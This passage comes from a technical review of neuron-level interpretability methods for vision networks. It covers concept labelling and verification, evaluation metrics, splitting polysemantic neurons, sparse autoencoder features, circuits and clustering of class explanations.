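The researchers first wrote a list of concepts. The valid ones included "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and the spurious ones included hair, plasters, rulers and reddish skin. They then used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions to match the neurons to these concepts. Some neurons matched valid concepts, but neuron 403 matched a measurement scale, neuron 508 a blue plaster and neuron 272 red skin.

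Finally, they computed each neuron's relevance on the test images. The network relied strongly on red skin and blue plasters as evidence for "other", and it used the measurement scale slightly more for "melanoma". A plaster doesn't indicate whether a lesion is cancerous, so these are shortcuts.

The researchers tried two corrections. One was to remove 40 of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer, without retraining. The other was to retrain the network after deleting training images that contained the artefacts and pasting artefacts onto random images, so that the artefacts no longer indicated the class. Both corrections slightly raised accuracy on test images without artefacts, and accuracy on melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

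Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. After the 40 neurons were removed, adding a red tint to images of other conditions still cut accuracy on those images by more than 20%. The audit had correctly identified a weakness, but other neurons evidently contributed to it too. The labels were more useful for finding bad training images than for choosing which neurons to delete.

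Fraunhofer HHI developed the method, and its summary, *SemanticLens*, describes it as needing minimal human input. But the audit still depended on people to list the concepts and decide which were valid. Neurons that match nothing on the list need separate inspection. In a ResNet-50, inspecting such neurons showed that the model unexpectedly used as evidence for "ox" palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, who often appeared with oxen in the training images.

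Dreyer and colleagues tested this finding with generated images that contained no ox. An Indian person, a palm tree or a cart alone rarely gave an "ox" score as high as a real ox did. When all three appeared together, "ox" was among the network's top five classes for more than half of the images.

### Verifying labels with new images

A label based on top images is a hypothesis, and one can test it on images that played no part in choosing it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this in three steps:

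1. Select neurons that respond much more strongly to some images than to most. A neuron qualifies if the activation it exceeds on only 1% of images is more than ten times its median. Keep its top 20 images.
2. Crop these images to the part with the strongest response and group similar crops. CLIP then picks two labels for each group, so a neuron can have several meanings.
3. Generate images from each label and measure the activation rate, the share that activates the neuron more strongly than 99% of the dataset's images do. Discard labels with a below-average rate.

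For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the method proposed two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98 respectively, so the method discarded "small round beards".

On a ResNet-50, the remaining labels had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect and 50.2% for WWW. But discarding below-average labels automatically raises the average. The rate without the verification step, 72.9%, is a fairer comparison with the other methods, though it still benefits from leaving out neurons with no clear preference.

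Each final-layer neuron corresponds to a known class, so its label can also be checked against the correct class name. The method's labels had a similarity of 0.791 to the correct names, barely above CLIP-Dissect's 0.787, and the method is therefore better at rejecting bad labels than at finding good ones.

Verification also depends on the image generator. On a network trained on satellite images, the activation rate was 75.5%, partly because the generated images looked quite different from real ones.

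A neuron that responds to most images of a concept may also respond to many other images, so a high activation rate alone doesn't establish what it detects. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons in a scene classifier, requiring at least 80% of a label's images to activate the neuron. One neuron labeled "snowy mountain" responded to 95% of snowy mountain images but also to 53% of other images, so its label describes only a small part of what activates it.

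### Measures that reward the wrong label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates the problem with a neuron that responds only to pets and a dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Here, recall is the share of the neuron's active images that fit the label, and precision is the share of the label's images that activate the neuron.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
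|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that detects pets, the label "animal" has perfect recall although it is too broad, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision although they are too narrow. Asking people whether a label fits the neuron's top images measures only recall. Ji and colleagues' activation rate is precision measured on generated images, so it does not distinguish "dog" from "pet".

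The paper's two sanity checks test for these errors. One deletes a random half of a correct concept's labels, and the other adds about as many wrong ones. A measure passes if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons in each test. Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Precision fell for only 46% of real neurons when labels were missing.

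Most failures involve rare concepts. If a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, adding 10 wrong labels doubles the number of positive labels but affects only 0.1% of all labels, so a measure such as accuracy barely changes. Even correlation fails if half of the test images are chosen because they activate the neuron most strongly, a common way to reduce labelling costs.

Generated images have a related weakness: we know that they fit the label, but not which other images in the dataset also fit it. Tests based on them therefore favour labels that are too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.97 on a ResNet-50 for separating a label's generated images from others, but the correlation between the neurons' activations and how well real images matched the labels was only about 0.08. A second model judged the match, and its errors may explain part of the gap. Still, a label can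 do very well on generated images and predict little about the neuron's response to real ones.

A low activation rate is good evidence against a label, but a high rate shows only that the label covers something the neuron responds to. Checking whether the label covers everything the neuron responds to requires real images from the neuron's full range of activations and a measure that passes both tests.

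### Splitting a polysemantic neuron

A label that names only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron is too narrow. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) gives the example of a ResNet neuron whose top images include both hairy dogs and mazes. The method splits such a neuron into several "virtual" neurons, assuming that each meaning reaches it through different neurons in the layer below.

For each of the neuron's 100 most activating images, PURE computes how much every neuron i in the layer below contributed to the activation of neuron k:

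Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ.

Each contribution is calculated as activation times gradient, with the neuron's activation in place of the class score. This gives each image a list of contributions. K-means clustering, which groups nearby points around shared centres, then sorts the lists into two or more clusters, and each cluster becomes a virtual neuron. The cluster centre nearest to a new image's list shows which meaning is active in that image.

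A small example shows why contributions work better than activations. Suppose that a neuron adds up the activations of a fur detector and a line detector, and ignores a sky detector:

| Image | Activations (fur, lines, sky) | Contributions (fur, lines, sky) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 5, 0, 9 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Dog indoors | 5, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Hedge maze | 0, 5, 0 | 0, 5, 0 |

The neuron has an activation of 5 on all three images. The two dogs are 9 apart when compared by activations, while the indoor dog and the maze are 7.1 apart, so clustering would put the indoor dog with the maze. Comparing contributions instead makes the two dogs identical, because the sky had no effect on the neuron.

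Dreyer and colleagues saw the same effect in a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Aeroplanes and boats in the images changed the activations but contributed little to the neuron's response. Other neurons split cleanly into quite different meanings, such as lipstick and wild boar.

To measure the gains, they compared the CLIP vectors of the cropped images. A good split gives small distances within clusters and large distances between them. On a ResNet-101, PURE separated the images better than an earlier method that clusters the activations of the neuron's own layer. It did almost as well as clustering the crops with DINOv2, a large vision model they used as the ideal for visual similarity. The same pattern held for two smaller ResNets and for three to five clusters.

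However, the evaluation relied only on CLIP, with no human ratings. The user also has to choose the number of clusters, so PURE will split a neuron even if it has only one meaning. PURE also can't find a meaning that doesn't appear among the top 100 images.

PURE doesn't change the network, so later layers still receive a single number from the neuron, whether it responded to a dog or a maze. The virtual neurons make it easier to tell what the neuron responded to in a particular image.

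### Neurons that respond to an absence

Some neurons are more active when a concept is missing from an image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and another input that keeps the absence-encoding neuron active.

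For example, suppose that a neuron computes ReLU(s − t), where s is the response to an Irish setter's coat and t is the response to another breed's snout:

| Image | s | t | Neuron's activation | Attribution to the coat | Attribution to the snout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish setter | 4 | 0 | 4 | +4 | 0 |
| Setter beside another dog | 4 | 3 | 1 | +4 | −3 |

When an image shows only the setter, an attribution map marks only the coat. It cannot mark the other breed's snout, which is absent, even though adding that snout would lower the activation from 4 to 1. The neuron's top images don't reveal this effect either, because they are the images least likely to contain the snout. Someone who looked at both the map and the top images would conclude that the neuron detects only the coat.

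Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, non-target attribution, computes the attributions for a class on images of other classes. The missing concept appears in some of those images and receives a negative attribution, like the −3 in the example. The second is to look at the images or patches that give the neuron its lowest value before the ReLU, because the ReLU would turn all negative values into zero.

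To test whether real networks have such neurons, they took each neuron's 100 most activating images and pasted a small patch into a corner. The table shows the average activation in the final layer before the classifier:

| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

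In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches removed most of the activation and random patches removed little, so damage to the image can't explain the drop. The evidence for the vision transformer is weaker because a random patch caused 0.04 of the 0.10 drop.

Neurons that mattered for one class often encoded the absence of features from a similar class. For instance, a channel that supported "Border collie" was suppressed by features of the Leonberger, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues found this by looking at examples, so it isn't clear how common the pattern is.

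A network can also use the absence of a feature as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on skin images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. A common correction penalises attributions to the patch when the network predicts "benign", but the network can still use the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Hesse and colleagues therefore also penalised the patch's attributions for "malignant" on benign images, which roughly doubled the computation.

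| Training | Average accuracy without patches | Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 0% |
| Correction for presence | 77% | 17% |
| Correction for presence and absence | 81% | 43% |

On images without patches, the full correction matched a network trained on data without the shortcut. However, the last column shows that some bias remained. The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. Hesse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the correction removed the bias.

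## Neuron groups, learned features and circuits as units of explanation

Polysemantic neurons, such as the one that PURE split into one part for hairy dogs and another for mazes, have no single good label. Other neurons, such as the four button filters in VGG-16, overlap so much that it is hard to say what each one adds. Both problems may come from using the single neuron as the unit of explanation, so researchers have tried using groups of neurons and features learned by a second network. They have also traced circuits, which consist of units and the connections between them.

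### The case against single neurons and the case for them

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across several neurons. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | 0 | 1 |
| Lettering | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An image with lettering of strength 5 gives activations of 3 and 4. Someone reading the neurons one by one would report wheels and fur, and miss the lettering. If the class weights are +1 and −0.5, the neurons contribute +3 and −2, which looks like strong evidence both for and against the class. The lettering as a whole contributes 5 × (0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = +1, the same class score as the two neuron contributions added together.

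Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call this arrangement superposition and say that it makes a network's own neurons fundamentally uninterpretable. Bau and colleagues' rotation test is evidence against such a strong claim, because AlexNet's neurons matched far more concepts than random mixtures of them did. But AlexNet is a convolutional network, and Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, say that neurons in vision transformers are more polysemantic.

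Neurons also have practical advantages. They are already in the network, so getting them takes no extra training. Their activations are the exact numbers the network computes with, so a full list of neurons leaves nothing out. Researchers can also ablate a neuron directly. Learned features only approximate the activations, which adds error to every explanation and intervention.

### Groups for a single image

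*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* forms groups from the activations of one image. It flattens a layer's cube of activations into a matrix, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and applies non-negative matrix factorisation:

fₖ(p) ≈ Σ_g u_g(p) · v_g(k).

Each group g has a map u_g, which shows where it is active, and a list of weights v_g, which shows how much of each channel it contains. The group's contribution is activation times gradient, applied to its share of the activations:

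c_g = Σₚ Σₖ u_g(p) · v_g(k) · ∂S/∂fₖ(p).

In the three-neuron network with neurons A, B and C, two groups reproduce the activations exactly. One contains A and B at position 1 and contributes +0.5. The other contains C at positions 3 and 4 and contributes +1. The explanation is shorter, but it no longer shows that A and B have contributions of opposite sign, because the factorisation depends only on where neurons are active.

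The article suggests factorising activations to find what the network detected, gradients to find what would change its output, and attributions to find what caused the present output. Factorising the attributions would still put A and B together, but with weights of opposite sign if the method allows negative values.

Each set of groups fits only the image it came from, so the groups are useful for explaining one decision but not for comparing two, unless one factorises the activations of many images together. The article demonstrates its groups on GoogLeNet and describes its displays as speculative.

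### NeurFlow's groups

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looks for groups of neurons that apply to a whole class. The researchers start at the class's output neuron and work down through the network. For each neuron, they cut the images of the class into patches and keep the 50 patches that activate the neuron most. They define the neuron's core neurons as the 16 in the layer below whose removal would change this list most.

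A layer of 2,048 channels has more than 10³⁹ possible sets of 16, too many to test. The method therefore uses integrated gradients to score how much each lower neuron contributes to the target neuron's activation on the 50 patches, and keeps the 16 with the largest absolute scores.

NeurFlow then handles polysemantic neurons by clustering each neuron's patches by their activations in the layer below. Two neurons join the same group if a cluster of one resembles a cluster of the other, so a neuron with several meanings can belong to several groups. The strength of a connection between two groups is the sum of the normalised scores between their neurons. Because NeurFlow clusters by activations, while PURE clusters by contributions, NeurFlow may separate two patches because of a difference that does not affect the neuron.

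Cao and colleagues decide whether a group's feature is present in an image by dividing each neuron's activation by its maximum and taking the geometric mean. The group scores high only if all its neurons respond. For example, two neurons at 0.9 give 0.9, but one at 0.9 and one at 0.01 give 0.09. The geometric mean helps with polysemantic neurons. If one neuron responds to dogs and mazes and another to dogs and cars, only dogs should make both respond strongly.

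For the class "bee", a late layer of a ResNet-50 had three groups of neurons, for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most images that the network wrongly classified as "bee" scored high for petals and green backgrounds. Masking either of those groups stopped the network from predicting "bee", while masking random neurons hardly changed the probabilities.

The scores predicted the effects of removal fairly well. When one neuron was removed, the scores' correlation with the change in the target neuron's patches was above 0.6 in every layer tested of ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. The correlation fell as more neurons were removed at once, as expected if neurons can replace each other. Cao and colleagues worked mainly on convolutional networks. They also looked only at the strongest activations, so the groups may not describe what the neurons do at ordinary activation levels.

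### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder learns the patterns themselves. It is a second network that takes the activations x of one layer, rewrites them as a few active features z, and tries to rebuild x from those features. In the common TopK design, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. There are usually many more features than neurons.

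Suppose that an autoencoder has learned the patterns (1, 0) for wheels, (0, 1) for fur and (0.6, 0.8) for lettering, and may use only one feature at a time. For the activations (3, 4), the scores are 3 for wheels, 4 for fur and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for lettering. The autoencoder keeps only lettering, which has the highest score, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Wheels of strength 3 plus fur of strength 4 would give the same activations but would require two features.

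A feature's contribution follows from its pattern dᵢ in the decoder:

cᵢ = zᵢ · (dᵢ · ∂S/∂x).

This gives +1 for the lettering. The difference x − x̂ also has a contribution, called the error term, which does not belong to any feature. A feature has a value at every position, so it has an activation map, as a neuron does.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last stage has 768 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, and Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the activations at single grid positions. One feature responded mainly to the struts between a biplane's wings, and others to the windows of business jets and of airliners.

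Not every feature corresponded to a single part. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to engines, and only on the Boeing 737, so it may represent that aircraft more than landing gear.

Removing a feature also takes more care than removing a neuron. Sharma encodes the activations, sets the feature to zero, decodes the result and runs the rest of the classifier. Encoding and decoding alone can change the class score, so the experiment needs a comparison run that encodes and decodes without removing anything. The autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations, so this change should be small.

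### How interpretable the features are in vision models

Kim and colleagues compared autoencoder features with neurons in vision transformers. For each layer, they rated a mix of 640 neuron and feature displays as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which displays showed neurons and which showed features. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found the features clearly more interpretable in every layer.

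The autoencoders take in the residual stream, the vector for each token to which every attention head and MLP block adds its output. The neurons in the comparison therefore appear to be coordinates of this vector, not hidden units of MLP blocks. There is less reason to expect a coordinate to have its own meaning, because no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, as GELU does on each hidden unit. The result may exaggerate the advantage of the autoencoders' features over MLP neurons.

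A test from September 2026 was less encouraging. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a score from research on language models, which measures how well a description of a feature predicts its activations:

1. Cut each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have a model caption every square.
2. Show a language model the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate the feature, and ask what the feature detects.
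3. Show it the description with captions from ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the autoencoders reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variance, but their average interpretability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that people can understand the features. Other measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with each other.

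Scores varied widely with the type of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders with about 20% of their features active scored 0.02 to 0.16, while a type with under 1% active scored 0.28 to 0.43. Sparsity can't fully explain this, since a third type with half of its features active scored 0.15 to 0.35.

Some of the scores may be low because the captions lose visual detail. Shuffling the captions lowered the score for one autoencoder from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions do carry useful information. In a survey, the language model's scores for 14 images had a correlation of 0.62 with those of 16 people, but the images covered only two features.

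All 27 results concern autoencoder features, so they don't show that neurons would have scored better. They are compatible with the ratings by Kim and colleagues, because features can be easier to interpret than neurons but still hard.

### A replacement model for vision transformers

Kim and colleagues also used the features to trace how a decision develops from layer to layer. Their replacement model replaces the residual stream at each layer with an autoencoder's features plus an error term. To keep the graph small, they average each feature over all the tokens, so the graph no longer shows where in the image a feature was active.

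The importance of a connection from a feature u to a feature d in the next layer is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′),

where m is the logit of the class minus the average logit of all classes, and u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. This is attribution patching applied to one connection. They pick the most important features in the last layer, then those in the layer below with the strongest connections to the ones already picked, and so on down to the first layer.

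Three features per layer gave a readable account of how the model classified a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. The model used features for green in its early layers, round shapes from layer 6 and round fruits by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smith apples appeared in layer 9 and dominated the final decision.

To test such circuits, they measured faithfulness as the share of m that remains when the model keeps only the units in the circuit. They averaged it over circuits of many sizes and 1,500 ImageNet images. The three models were a vision transformer trained on labels (ViT), one trained without labels (DINOv2) and CLIP:

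| Units in the circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Neurons chosen with plain gradients | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Neurons chosen with corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features chosen with plain gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features chosen with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

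Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the correction removes or rescales some of the routes they take back through the network. Without the correction, the chosen neurons did hardly better than random ones. A neuron circuit may therefore perform poorly because of poor scores as much as because of the use of neurons as the unit.

Even with corrected gradients, features did far better than neurons, partly because an autoencoder concentrates the activations in a few features, while most neurons are always somewhat active. Neurons can still explain the decision, since a circuit that kept all of them would be perfectly faithful, but features give shorter explanations.

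The circuits can also contain error terms. For example, a circuit for a feature that detects the left side of objects included the error term of layer 2. An error term helps a circuit reproduce the model's output but does not explain how the model computed it.

Kim and colleagues used the features to reduce the model's reliance on shortcuts. For example, ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the circuit for one such photograph contained a graffiti feature. They removed one such shortcut feature for each of seven classes. The model became better at distinguishing real members of those classes from images with only the shortcut (AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

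### Neuron paths through vision transformers

Wang and colleagues kept single neurons but chose them jointly, forming a "neuron path" with one hidden unit from the MLP block of every layer. Scoring each neuron separately had given them almost opposite results for two vision transformers with nearly identical structures, with the important neurons in different layers. Choosing one neuron per layer prevents a few layers from dominating, but it also means that the explanation includes every layer, even one that mattered little.

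They score a set of neurons with activations w₁ to w_N by

J = Σₙ wₙ · ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂F/∂wₗ dα,

where F is the probability of the correct class, and all the chosen neurons rise together from zero to their full activations as α goes from 0 to 1. The search starts with the first layer, adds the neuron that gives the highest score, and then repeats this in each later layer.

The formula looks like integrated gradients, but it multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradients of all the chosen neurons, not just its own. Suppose F = 0.1a + 0.1b, with a = 1 and b = 3. Setting both neurons to zero lowers F by 0.4, and integrated gradients gives the same total. The joint score is (1 + 3) × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8. For the largest model, Wang and colleagues report a score of 1.0086, although a probability can't change by more than 1. The score can rank paths, but it doesn't measure how much a path contributed.

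When Wang and colleagues set the 12 neurons in each image's path to zero, the base vision transformer's accuracy fell by 2.4%. Removing the paths found by an earlier method lowered it by 0.5%, and removing the most active neuron in each layer didn't lower it at all. In a model first trained to fill in missing parts of images, the drop was 26.5%. The base model can evidently reach most of its answers without these 12 neurons, so they are only a small part of the explanation.

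At most layers, certain neurons appeared much more often than others in the paths for images of the same class. Wang and colleagues counted how often each neuron appeared for each class and compared the counts between classes by cosine similarity. Classes with similar meanings tended to have similar counts. These patterns make it less likely that the paths reflect accidents of single images.

In a further test, they kept the neurons that appeared most often for a class and set some or all of the other MLP neurons to zero. Accuracy held up well, and keeping five neurons per layer worked better than keeping more. They conclude that most neurons are redundant. However, they seem to have used each test image's correct class to choose which neurons to keep, which may itself have pushed the model towards the right answer.

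A neuron path also contains no measured connections. It lists neurons from successive layers that score highly together, but the neuron chosen in layer 5 doesn't have to affect the one chosen in layer 6.

### Circuits made of connections

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, search for the connections directly. The nodes in their method, Vi-CD, are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. An edge represents what an earlier node adds to the residual stream and a later node takes in. To limit the number of edges, all attention heads in a layer share one input node. A base vision transformer, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has about 2,000 edges under this scheme.

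The method needs a second version of every image, with the object removed. For a photograph of a zebra, a segmentation step cuts out the animal and an inpainting model fills the hole with plausible background. This gives a better comparison than filling the hole with black, which would look unlike anything in the vision model's training data.

Vi-CD then tests the edges one at a time. It replaces the value passing along an edge with the one from the inpainted image, and drops the edge from the circuit if the class logit hardly changes. The remaining edges carry the information the model needs to recognise the object. Żukowska and colleagues used 128 correctly classified images for each class.

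On a base vision transformer, the circuits kept near-perfect accuracy with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. The best gradient-based method needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and a simpler gradient method performed close to random. This fits the poor results Kim and colleagues got with plain gradients.

However, the accuracy figures come from images of the class in question, so a circuit that favoured this class on every image would also do well. Better evidence comes from attacks in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture to fool CLIP. Żukowska and colleagues found the circuits that carried the written word and suppressed its signal in them. For large text, the attacks' success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing the signal in random circuits of the same size didn't have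 this effect.

The inpainted images keep their backgrounds, so an edge that carries only background information doesn't affect the test and is left out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues intend this, because they want to find how the model recognises the object. Testing whether a model recognises boats by the water would need a different kind of altered image. The edges outside the circuit still carry the background, so the circuit doesn't produce the answer on its own.

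Repeated runs with different images of the same class gave circuits whose edges had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues think that the model has several routes to the same answer. If so, a circuit shows one sufficient route, and the model may still use edges that are missing from that circuit.

### Attribution graphs in vision-language models

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traces features in Gemma-3-4B, a model that gives written answers to questions about images. An image encoder turns the picture into 256 tokens, and a 34-layer language model processes these together with the text.

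A transcoder was trained for each MLP block of the language model. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the block's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. This makes it possible to follow a feature through the block. An error node holds the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the block's actual output.

An attribution graph connects the features that are active for one image and prompt. The attribution from a feature s to a later feature t is

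A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t),

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w is the rate at which t's input changes with it. To compute w, they hold the attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed at their values for that prompt. The attributions arriving at a feature then add up exactly to its input. They don't explain why the attention weights had those values, which is the same gap that relevance propagation has when it treats attention as fixed.

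The graph for a photograph of Mars included features related to space shuttles, although the photograph showed no shuttle. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features of Mars and activated those for Earth, and the later features and the answer changed to Earth. Only from about layer 20 onwards did they find features that combined an object's appearance with its meaning.

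These examples are persuasive, but Yang and colleagues chose the features by hand and judged the effects by inspection. The graphs also begin after the image encoder, so they can't show how the encoder recognised anything. The researchers had to rely on the encoder's attention maps to find which part of the picture an image token represents, and these maps sometimes failed to mark the relevant region.

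### Features near the cutoff

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, November 2026) raises a problem for graphs built on TopK features. It examines what happens in the next layer when one feature is set to zero. The usual graph predicts how the scores of the active features will change, but it assumes that the same features stay active.

In the example with one active feature, the activations (3, 4) gave lettering a score of 5 and fur a score of 4. Suppose removing a feature in the layer below changes the activations to (1, 4). The scores become 3.8 for lettering and 4 for fur. The autoencoder now selects fur, so lettering drops to zero and fur jumps from zero to 4, whereas the usual graph predicts that lettering drops to 3.8.

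Across five pairs of autoencoders, Li found that setting one feature to zero changed the selection of features in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On one pair, the usual graph's predictions had a median error of 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li's correction adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features and then selects again, which reduced the error to 0.121.

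Better predictions of the features did not improve predictions of the model's output. In a test on subject-verb agreement, the corrected graph had an average error of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. One reason is that the test held the error term fixed. In the example, when fur replaces lettering, the decoded activations go from (3, 4) to (0, 4), a change of 3, but the real activations change by only 2. The error term accounts for the difference.

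Li tested only Pythia language models, so the size of the problem in vision models is unknown. It could well occur there, since Kim and colleagues used TopK autoencoders and Yang and colleagues used TopK transcoders. Averaging a feature over hundreds of image tokens, as Kim and colleagues do, may smooth out some of the jumps. The usual graph's error was only 0.075 for a pair of autoencoders that keep every positive score, so the error depends heavily on the selection rule.

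Li also trained several autoencoders on the same language model from different random starting points. Only 20% of the features in one autoencoder corresponded to a single feature in another, and the rest corresponded to combinations of features. So the features in an explanation depend partly on the autoencoder's random starting point, whereas a given network always has the same neurons.

### Fidelity, size and cost

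The published tests measure different things, so their numbers are only a rough guide to which unit is best:

| Unit | Size of the explanation | Fidelity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurFlow's neuron groups | Up to 16 core neurons for each neuron above them | Correlation above 0.6 with the effects of single removals | No training; gradients over 50 patches per neuron |
| Single neurons in a vision transformer | Same number of units as for features | 32% to 61% of the class logit | No training; the same search as for features |
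| Autoencoder features | As few as three per layer in the examples | 82% to 94% of the class logit | One autoencoder per layer; then a few seconds per image |
| Neuron path | 12 neurons in the base model | Removal lowers accuracy by 2.4% | No training; a separate score for every candidate neuron |
| Vi-CD circuit | About 200 edges | Near-perfect accuracy on the class | No training; at least one test per edge |
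| Attribution graph | Usually under 2,000 features, which people then group | Shown on examples | 480 GPU hours of training; 20 minutes per graph |

Only the comparison between neurons and autoencoder features used the same models, images and measure. Features did clearly better than neurons, provided the explanation had to be short.

An autoencoder is trained only once, so the training time per image falls as more images are traced. If Yang and colleagues traced 1,000 images, training would take about half a GPU hour per image. Interpreting the features would take far more time, because collecting the activations for the roughly 1,000 features in one graph took 20 GPU hours, and people still had to sort them by hand.

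Finding neuron paths requires no training, but the search is slow. The base model has 36,864 candidate neurons, and Wang and colleagues evaluated each score in 20 steps. Scoring the neurons one at a time would take more than 700,000 gradient computations per image.

For a single intervention on an existing model, neurons remain the simplest choice. Learned features are worth training for studying many decisions of the same model, provided that researchers check the labels and report the size of the error term. Vi-CD's circuits are useful for finding the route information takes, but a single node can be an entire MLP block with 3,072 neurons. Żukowska and colleagues suggest looking inside the blocks on that route for the neurons that carry the most meaning. Activation times gradient could be used to rank these neurons, although the results of Kim and colleagues suggest correcting the gradients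 first.

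## Grouping a class's images to find the features it comprises

An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, and a network may recognise some of them by features that others lack. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ships, where the wheelhouse is good evidence in some images and the sails or bow in others. Finding a class's features therefore requires combining the explanations of many images, and averaging is a poor way to combine them.

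### Why a class average misleads

Suppose neuron P detects sails and neuron Q detects wheelhouses. On half the images of ships, their contributions are (6, 0), and on the other half they are (0, 6). The average is (3, 3), which describes none of the images. Someone who saw only the average would think the network looks for ships with both sails and a wheelhouse.

Distance from the average is also a poor measure of how typical an image is. A ship with contributions of (3, 3) lies at the average, while every ordinary ship is 4.2 away from it. If we instead sort the images into two groups, centred on (6, 0) and (0, 6), the ordinary ships lie at their group's centre and the ship with both features stands out, 4.2 away from either centre.

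Averaging a class's attribution maps can also hide its features. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the average map for ships marks only the centre of the picture. Contributions with opposite signs can cancel out, so a neuron that adds 4 on half the images and subtracts 4 on the rest appears to do nothing.

The alternative is to group a class's images first and describe each group separately. Each group represents one prediction strategy, a typical pattern of contributions within the class. Researchers have grouped images by their attribution maps, by their activations and by their neurons' contributions.

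### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues group attribution maps. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of the class with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, and cluster the maps.
4. Check how clearly the groups separate, and inspect the images in them.

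Step 3 uses spectral clustering. In a common version, two maps hᵢ and hⱼ have the similarity

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If S is the table of all similarities and D contains its row sums on the diagonal, the method computes the eigenvalues of

L = I − D⁻¹S.

The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates the number of groups. For example, suppose four maps form two identical pairs, and the similarity between maps from different pairs is 0.1. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The large jump (the eigengap) after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

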